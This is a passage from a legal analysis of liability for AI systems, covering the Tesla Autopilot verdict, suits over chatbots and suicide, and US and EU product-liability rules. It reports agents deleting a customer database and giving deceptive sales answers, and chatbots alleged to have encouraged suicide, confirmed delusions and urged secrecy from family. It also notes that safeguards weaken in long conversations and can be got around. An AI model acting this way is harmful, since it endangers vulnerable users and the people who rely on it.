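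To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to examine its own system. It could produce the agent's logs and visible reasoning, or run the same sale several hundred times to see whether the false answers always favoured the seller. If interpretability research allowed, it could check whether the model had represented the crash when it wrote the sentence. The presumption therefore shifts the burden of understanding the system from the victim to the developer. A developer that kept no records and could not interpret its model would lose, which would give it a financial reason to do better next time. But developers would also have a reason to show the court only the evidence that helped them, so the buyer would still need discovery.

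The bill is less helpful when an agent is careless. Deleting something by mistake would count as a wrong only if a reasonable human would have avoided it, and it is unclear what kind of human a court should imagine. An agent can read thousands of pages in minutes and may still miss something a new employee would notice at once. Jurors could apply the familiar standard of an ordinary engineer, but they would then ignore much of what makes the agent useful and dangerous.

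### California's barred defence

California has passed a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, the argument that Rivers found so remarkable.

The law creates no new liability. A plaintiff must still prove negligence, a product defect or some other wrong, and defendants may still dispute causation, blame somebody else or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable or unpreventable, so the law may mainly discourage an argument that few companies wanted to make to a jury.

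Developers could still make much of the same argument by disputing foreseeability. If the rental firms in the PocketOS case sued in California, Anthropic could not defend itself just by arguing that the agent deleted the database on its own initiative, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen this particular deletion. To answer that, the rental firms would want to know how the model had behaved in testing and what earlier customers had reported, and most of that information would be in the companies' own files.

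## Tesla's Autopilot: a verdict that turned on recorded data

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* also needed information from the files of the company they were suing, because Tesla had the best record of how the fatal crash happened. They recovered that record more than five years after the crash. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, although the jurors had not learned how the car's neural networks worked.

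### The crash and the award

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

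McGee settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom threw out claims that Tesla had built the car badly and misrepresented it, but let a jury decide whether the car's design and warnings were defective. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) listed three design features that the plaintiffs criticised: drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, the car checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and its emergency brakes were designed only for obstacles in its own lane.

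The jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), it valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of those losses was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

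Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the rest, because Florida reserves punitive damages for extreme misconduct and a state appeals court refused them in *Tesla v. Banner*, an earlier Autopilot case that Tesla calls materially identical. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

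### The collision snapshot

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a file called a collision snapshot, which showed what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy too, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

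Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched the computer on, but Tesla had to withdraw his testimony when other evidence contradicted it. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computer back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had extracted data from wrecked Teslas before. Tesla proposed switching the computer on, but the hacker objected that this could destroy the evidence and worked from a copy instead. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash.

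He used the data to make a video for the jury. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that the video showed how much time an attentive driver would have had. At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so an alarm at that point might have come too late for McGee, who was looking at the floor, but automatic braking could still have slowed the car.

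The data's disappearance may have influenced the jury more than its contents. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. Tesla complains that three witnesses testified only about its handling of the data, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury this handling showed "consciousness of guilt", even though Bloom had ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury had awarded those damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, Tesla might have paid much less had it handed over the snapshot at the start. That ought to encourage companies to keep good records and produce them promptly. But the hacker says Tesla has since tightened its control of crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed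 today.

### What the jury could judge without the network

The snapshot recorded what the car's software had detected but not how, and the plaintiffs did not need to know how. The car failed to brake for the Tahoe at least partly because Tesla had designed its emergency brakes for obstacles in the lane ahead. A jury could decide whether the engineers' choice was reasonable.

The same is true of the other two features. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot shut him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using it. Tesla recorded all this without significantly restricting his use of the system. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242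 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers from the verdict that the jury accepted the plaintiffs' criticisms of where Autopilot worked and how it checked attention.

Public investigators had raised both problems. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. It sent the recommendations to six companies, including Tesla, which did not reply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. All of this was in the record before trial, though the jury may not have seen every item.

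Tesla also used evidence from outside the network. Its expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo towards a parked vehicle to show that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph as too different from the accident, but allowed his nighttime tests at about 60 mph. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues on appeal that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. Courts have sometimes imposed such a duty, as one did on the tugboat owners without radios, and it can be useful when a whole industry is taking too little care.

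### Whether opacity defeats proof of fault

Some legal scholars expected cases like this to be much harder. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin predicted that lawsuits over highly automated cars would become expensive disputes about "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". They proposed that, once such cars were common, manufacturers should pay for the injuries the cars caused without anyone having to prove a defect. Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) argues more broadly that courts ask what a defendant intended, what it could foresee and what caused the harm, and that an opaque system may leave no usable evidence on any of these. Bathaee would relax the legal tests for opaque or unsupervised systems and keep the traditional ones where a human is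 supervising.

Bryan Casey replied in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) that courts do not need to open this black box, since they already judge human mistakes without understanding the brain. Ramakrishnan agrees. He points out that courts look at a carmaker's policies, its decisions to release a product and the product's overall death rate in negligence suits, and at an employer's training and accident records in suits over failure to supervise staff. The same kinds of evidence exist for self-driving cars.

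*Benavides* supports Casey and Ramakrishnan, although the claims were for strict product liability rather than negligence. Florida lets plaintiffs prove a defective design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which takes much the same evidence as proving negligence. Despite the system's opacity, the plaintiffs persuaded a jury that the design was defective and that Tesla's conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness, as punitive damages require.

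The case was also easier than the ones Abraham and Rabin had in mind, because a human was supposed to be supervising the car. If Tesla had designed the car to brake for a vehicle parked across the end of a road and it had failed to, the plaintiffs might have had to ask why the network missed the Tahoe. They could have avoided much of that question by testing the car repeatedly in similar scenes. A high failure rate would have been strong evidence of a defect, but it would not have shown what a better-designed network would have done that night.

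Many disputes about AI agents could be decided the same way as *Benavides*. A jury does not need to understand Claude's weights to decide whether a cloud provider should ask for confirmation before deleting a customer's database. Fault is harder to prove when the only possible precaution was to train the model differently, because the jury then has no simple missing feature to consider.

### Whether the lapse caused the crash

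A plaintiff must also show that the company's lapse caused the harm, which Weil thinks is especially difficult with AI because it is opaque. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Tesla also argued that better warnings would have made no difference, because McGee had never read the manual. Bloom still held that his conduct did not clear Tesla, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision", as EVMagz quotes her. On this view, Autopilot helped cause the crash by making McGee think it was safe to look away, and his testimony was better evidence of that than anything inside the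 network could have been.

In other cases nobody may be able to tell whether blocking the system would have prevented the crash. Suppose distracted drivers had 100 crashes while using a system on unsuitable roads, and blocking it there would have prevented 40 of them. Each victim could show only a 40% chance that the missing block made the difference. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject every claim, and the company would pay nothing for the 40 crashes it caused. If the court relaxed the rule for everyone, the company would have to pay for all 100. Detailed records could help separate the cases, for example by showing which drivers looked away only when the system was on.

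Besides *Zuchowicz*, Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962) to show that courts relax the rule. A ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay in full. Juries also usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. Some courts and legislatures go further and presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports a recent Florida example involving Ford.

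Strict liability would not remove every doubt about causation. If it is unclear whether a hacker needed a model's help to attack a power company, the victims face that doubt under either rule. Ramakrishnan suspects that evidence of carelessness would still influence judges in such cases.

### Rules that make the data exist

The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computer. Safety rules can make such evidence less dependent on luck, although the American rules would not have guaranteed the plaintiffs the snapshot. US regulations do not require cars to have an event data recorder, but if a carmaker installs one, they specify what it must store and require the carmaker to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale. The standard for cars of that period covered the last five seconds before a crash, including speed, braking and accelerator use. NHTSA issued a rule in December 2024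 that extends this to 20 seconds in later models. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

A recorder of this kind would have shown McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, evidence that helped Tesla's case. It would not have shown what the cameras detected or how often Autopilot had locked him out. A year before the crash, Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla kept its data in a format only the company could read, while investigators could easily read an aircraft's black box.

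Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and systems like Autopilot. Under the order as amended in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if a driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For cars that drive themselves, the order also covers many less serious crashes. These reports could reveal a pattern that no single victim would notice. But they do not include the number of miles driven, so courts cannot use them to calculate the accident rates that Ramakrishnan wants them to consider. A company whose cars automatically report crashes to it may also look worse than one that rarely learns of its cars' crashes.

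Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars the government authorises to drive themselves. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, will be responsible for how each car drives. Regulations can require that company to collect and share safety data, and withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. Official inspectors will investigate accidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

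These duties would not have covered McGee's car, since Autopilot needs a driver who is paying attention. However, the Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. NHTSA similarly complained that the name "Autopilot" suggested the driver was not in control.

Compensation in Britain will follow a rule from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act adapts. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may have to prove a defect to do so, but the victim does not have to prove one to be paid. The insurer is also much better able than an injured pedestrian to hire experts and demand data. Even if it never finds out why a particular car crashed, it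 can compare claims across thousands of cars and charge more to insure the models that crash most.

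## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

A chatbot usually leaves a better record of what went wrong than a car does, because the user's account holds every word of the conversation. Families who sue over a suicide can therefore start with the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* took more than five years to recover. But they also face the question of whether a program that writes text is legally a product, which was not an obstacle in *Benavides* because that case was about a car.

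### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked one of the characters what she would say if he came home to her right then. The reply urged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

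Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left, started Character Technologies and released their own chatbot. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

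The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025, taking Garcia's allegations as true, she let all but one of the claims go ahead, including negligence, failure to warn and a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing. She dismissed the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, partly because any outrageous conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

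Courts do not normally treat words or ideas as products. If a video game inspires a player to stab someone, the victim's family cannot usually bring a product claim over the story. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a lawsuit that blamed it for distracting a driver. Conway similarly held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's design complaints included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. Ramakrishnan describes the ruling as holding that chatbots are products, which is a little broader than what Conway wrote. Her distinction is also hard to apply to a language model, because mannerisms such as typing "Uhm" and insisting on being a real person are themselves expressed in words.

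The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

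That question is awkward for developers, because a company that says nobody chose its chatbot's words has a weaker claim to be expressing anything, while one that says its staff shaped them will find it harder to deny responsibility for them. Critics think the ruling was wrong. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result unfortunate, and the free-speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, complains that Conway's analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. They have a good point about readers, since someone who asks a chatbot about politics has an interest in the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it. But even a court that agreed with them could allow a claim about a missing age check, because that claim does not depend on any particular message.

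In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling, and nobody has established that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never used the software to end a conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the parents,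 OpenAI did use such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

The Raines also blame the way OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to their complaint, Altman brought the launch forward to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, which left one week for safety testing that had been planned to take months. They later added that OpenAI had loosened its written instructions to its models on suicide. It had once told them to refuse such conversations, but by the launch it was telling them not to change the subject or end the conversation.

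In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said it had tested how GPT-4o handled mental health before releasing the model. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

The Raines' case is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which the Superior Court of California is handling together in San Francisco. There were twelve at first, and the motion to combine them described eight, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). No jury has heard the Raines' evidence. In August 2026, a year after they sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving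 the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that helps represent the Raines, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. That charge lets the states avoid much of the argument about whether ChatGPT is a product.

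### What has come to light

Most of the evidence in these two cases did not come from discovery. The parents had their sons' conversations. The *Washington Post* had reported on GPT-4o's hurried testing in July 2024, and OpenAI had published versions of its instructions to its models. Even for one of the internal warnings at Google, that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text, Conway's order quotes a published research paper. The lawsuits drew far more attention to this material by collecting it and connecting it to particular deaths. When Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate, she attached Character Technologies' motion to dismiss.

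The information-production theory predicts that negligence suits will uncover more than this, but *Garcia* settled before any internal records came out at trial. The Raines may get further, and internal records matter more in their case. Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, but only OpenAI's files and employees can show whether Altman overruled staff who wanted more time, as the Raines allege.

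OpenAI's most useful concession came on the day the Raines sued, when it published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The post does not prove that the safeguards failed Adam for this reason, or that better ones would have saved him. But it makes it harder for the company to say, at least in later cases, that it could not have known of the weakness.

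As in *Benavides*, none of this evidence required looking inside the model. Interpretability might help OpenAI discover why the safeguards weaken and repair them, but the Raines do not need to know the reason to win.

### Two tests for a defective design

California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect in two ways. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

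The consumer expectations test works for flagrant behaviour, since nobody expects a chatbot to help a child plan his death. It is less useful for failures that develop gradually, because people have no settled expectation about how a chatbot should respond to a lonely teenager who has sent it hundreds of sad messages, or when it should stop playing a character he has fallen in love with. California courts reserve the test for questions that ordinary experience can answer, so a company can argue that a dispute about training belongs under the risk-benefit test instead.

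The second test weighs risks against benefits. The plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. In California, the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

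A jury can make this comparison when the alternative is a feature added around the model. Suppose a company could end every conversation that its software rated as very likely to involve self-harm and show the user a crisis line. If this stopped 10,000 conversations a month, 2,000 of them with people in real danger, the other 8,000 might be with novelists, nursing students and people grieving for a friend. The jury would have to weigh the interruptions against the lives that might be saved, and consider whether an abrupt ending could make some of the people in danger feel worse.

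The comparison is much harder when the complaint is about the model's tendencies, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. If the developer's standing instructions told the model to please people, an expert could change them and see what happened. But most of a model's behaviour comes from training, and Ramakrishnan describes the resulting weights as "discovered rather than designed". A model trained differently would also answer millions of other questions differently, and nobody would know how until someone had paid to train it. The benefits are also hard to weigh, since some users told reporters that GPT-4o had helped them through depression.

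Plaintiffs could partly solve this problem by replaying the conversation with a rival's model, as Tesla's expert tested other carmakers' cars. If three competing models from the same year all generated replies urging the boy to call someone and GPT-4o did not, that would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible. A model released two years later would be weaker evidence, because its developer might have used methods nobody had in 2024.

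Neither test deals well with the allegation about rushed testing, because a week of testing is not part of a model's design. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about an alternative design in such a case would confuse them, and that a negligence claim would address the question more directly. The Raines have also claimed negligence, but in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design sound and also find that its maker had designed it negligently. If a jury found nothing wrong with GPT-4o's design, OpenAI could use *Lambert* to attack a verdict that it had been negligent.

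### When the behaviour itself is evidence

A judge will normally let a negligence claim reach a jury only if the plaintiff has some evidence of carelessness. Such evidence may be hard to get when most experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let a model's plainly wrongful behaviour count as that evidence.

He adapts it from an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw how it happened. Many states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. One traditional version applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. That requirement fits chatbots poorly, because the user helps steer the conversation.

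Ramakrishnan wants courts to ask instead whether the model behaved like a human wrongdoer or violated a clear expectation of safety. Either question could cover a case such as that of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an allegation that ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him.

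The doctrine would only let the plaintiff take her case to a jury, which could still decide that the developer had been careful. She would also have to prove that the model's behaviour caused the harm. The doctrine is therefore milder than Rhode Island's bill, which could hold even a careful developer liable. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability for a few extreme kinds of behaviour, such as confirming the delusions of someone who is clearly psychotic.

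Some conversations would be hard to classify. The last messages between Sewell and the character never mentioned suicide, and someone who read only those messages might take them for a love scene. A court would have to decide whether the earlier exchanges about suicide made the character's affectionate reply a malfunction.

One failure is also uncertain evidence of a developer's carelessness. Suppose a careless developer's model encourages suicide once in every million conversations with people at risk, and a careful developer's model does so once in every ten million. If both have the same number of these conversations, ten of every eleven failures come from the careless developer, so a jury would be right to be suspicious. But if the careful developer has ten times as many, the two produce equal numbers of failures, and a single failure is no evidence of carelessness. A careful developer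 that had measured its failure rate could use it as a defense. The doctrine would therefore give developers a reason to run tests that fear of liability might otherwise discourage.

### Bills that would call AI a product

Several proposals would settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* is a bipartisan federal bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included similar claims in a much longer draft of a national AI law. State-level proposals include Vermont's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote for states to adopt.

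| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Defective design, poor warnings, broken express promises, unreasonably dangerous products | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025; not passed |
| Blackburn's draft | Mainly developers | The same claims, plus a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
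| Vermont H.792 | Developers, and deployers that substantially change or deliberately misuse a system | Failure to take reasonable care over design, warnings or express promises | Introduced in 2026; does not appear to have become law |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers as manufacturers, together with distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm | Defects in manufacture, design or warnings | Model bill, July 2026 |

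Under all four, a victim would still have to prove a defect, a broken promise or a lack of care, whereas a model bill on catastrophic harm would impose strict liability. In the Raines' case, a law like these would remove one of OpenAI's possible defences, but the arguments about design and causation would remain.

The AI LEAD Act's strongest provisions concern who pays for harm. The bill would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, including those between a developer and a deployer. If the developer were bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim could make the deployer pay instead. That risk would give companies good reason to check a cheap model from an obscure developer before using it. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, if the victim had not yet sued.

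Vermont's bill is close to ordinary negligence, but it deals directly with the problem of trained models by including unexpected skills and behaviours in its definition of design. A plaintiff could propose different training data or more testing as the alternative design. One clause needs repair because, read literally, it requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer *did* take foreseeable uses into account. The bill also offers developers a safe harbour. A court would presume that a product was not defective if its developer had, among other things, tested it, reduced foreseeable risks and kept a data sheet that the state's attorney general could request. The data sheet would cover training data, known risks and the results of adversarial tests. The plaintiff could still rebut the presumption. The bill therefore uses liability to encourage developers to disclose information about their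 systems, though it would also put the data sheet's contents in the terms and conditions, where few users would read them.

Under the model act, a court deciding whether an AI model was defective would consider whether a human could understand, direct and override it well enough to have prevented the harm. A developer's inability to explain its model could therefore count against it. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. Everyone who contributed to the harm would be jointly liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

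Ramakrishnan illustrates a worry about product liability with a hobbyist who puts a free model online as part of an app, where it harms a suicidal user. It seems fair to sue the developer but not the hobbyist, yet the model act's definition of a deployer appears to include the hobbyist. Vermont's definition leaves out individuals and small businesses. Ramakrishnan also notes that product liability normally covers only things that a company sells or distributes, so it doesn't cover harm from a model that its developer is using internally. The AI LEAD Act and the Vermont bill both define developers to include those who build systems for their own use, which may close part of that gap.

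### Whether the companies changed their products

Both companies changed their products after families sued, but it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed. App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 until August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it did so the next month. By then Conway had ruled against it and other families had sued, but the Federal Trade Commission had also begun an inquiry, Garcia had testified to the Senate, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots.

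The timing is more suggestive for OpenAI. The post it published the day the Raines sued also set out plans to block harmful content better and make emergency services easier to reach. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later. The lawsuit and the news coverage probably hastened the announcement, though OpenAI may already have been working on some of these measures. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October 2026 the states were still complaining that some of OpenAI's safeguards were easy to get around.

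Some customers, however, wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, less than three weeks before the Raines sued, but brought it back within days because users who had grown attached to it protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then it faced a dozen lawsuits, but it also said that only about one user in a thousand still chose GPT-4o each day.

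## The European Union's new product liability rules

American legislators are still debating whether AI is a product, but in the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats all software as a product, including AI. The directive replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products that first go on the market, or into commercial use, after December 8, 2026. It combines liability for what systems do with required access to how they work, because a company that refuses to show a court relevant evidence about its product can lose the case for that reason.

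### Who pays, and for what

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. As in American product liability law, the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

The maker is liable, and the directive defines makers broadly. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that they include a company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand. The developer of the model inside the agent may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and then the victim can claim the full amount from either company. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. No contract can take these rights away. But a company that only uses AI is not a maker. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT and is liable for mistakes in them under the existing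 rules.

The directive also covers a company that builds a product for its own use, such as a model it runs only internally, if it first uses the product commercially in the EU. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business.

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) gives the example of an app that empties someone's photo library. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for work, so the rental firms in the PocketOS case would get nothing. It does not cover purely financial losses either, so JPMorgan's customers would still have to bear losses from AI agents, as ActuIA reports they do now.

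The rules are harder to apply to bad advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a reader was injured after an Austrian newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's words are information, while an injured user could argue that the software producing them is defective. Judge Conway faced much the same problem in the Character.AI case, but European courts will have to decide the question for themselves.

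### Updates, learning and the maker's defences

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the maker's control. A maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers remains responsible for how the model changes after release. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning once it is on the market. According to the preamble, a company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

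Under the directive, a third party's mistakes do not reduce what the maker owes the victim. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its one-third share of the compensation. A maker in Tesla's position under the directive would owe the victims all of it and could then try to recover some from the driver. However, European courts rarely award punitive damages, which made up most of the American verdict. The victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate her compensation.

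Under the defence that matters most for AI, a maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a developer could not rely on its own testers having missed something. It also covers the whole period in which the maker controls the product, so a developer that can update its model has to keep up with research. Opacity could still help a developer. If a model failed in an entirely new way and no method could have revealed the danger, the developer would owe nothing, although a claimant could reply that someone would have found it by running the model in enough situations.

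Member states can drop this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products.

### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by December 9, 2026. At least four had done so by the start of that month. Hungary was first, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Germany passed its law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989.

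Other countries will be late. In November a committee of the Swedish parliament backed a law that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, Januschewsky reports. In August, Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

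The delay matters because people cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but someone hurt by a new AI system in a country that missed the deadline may still have to argue about whether software is a product.

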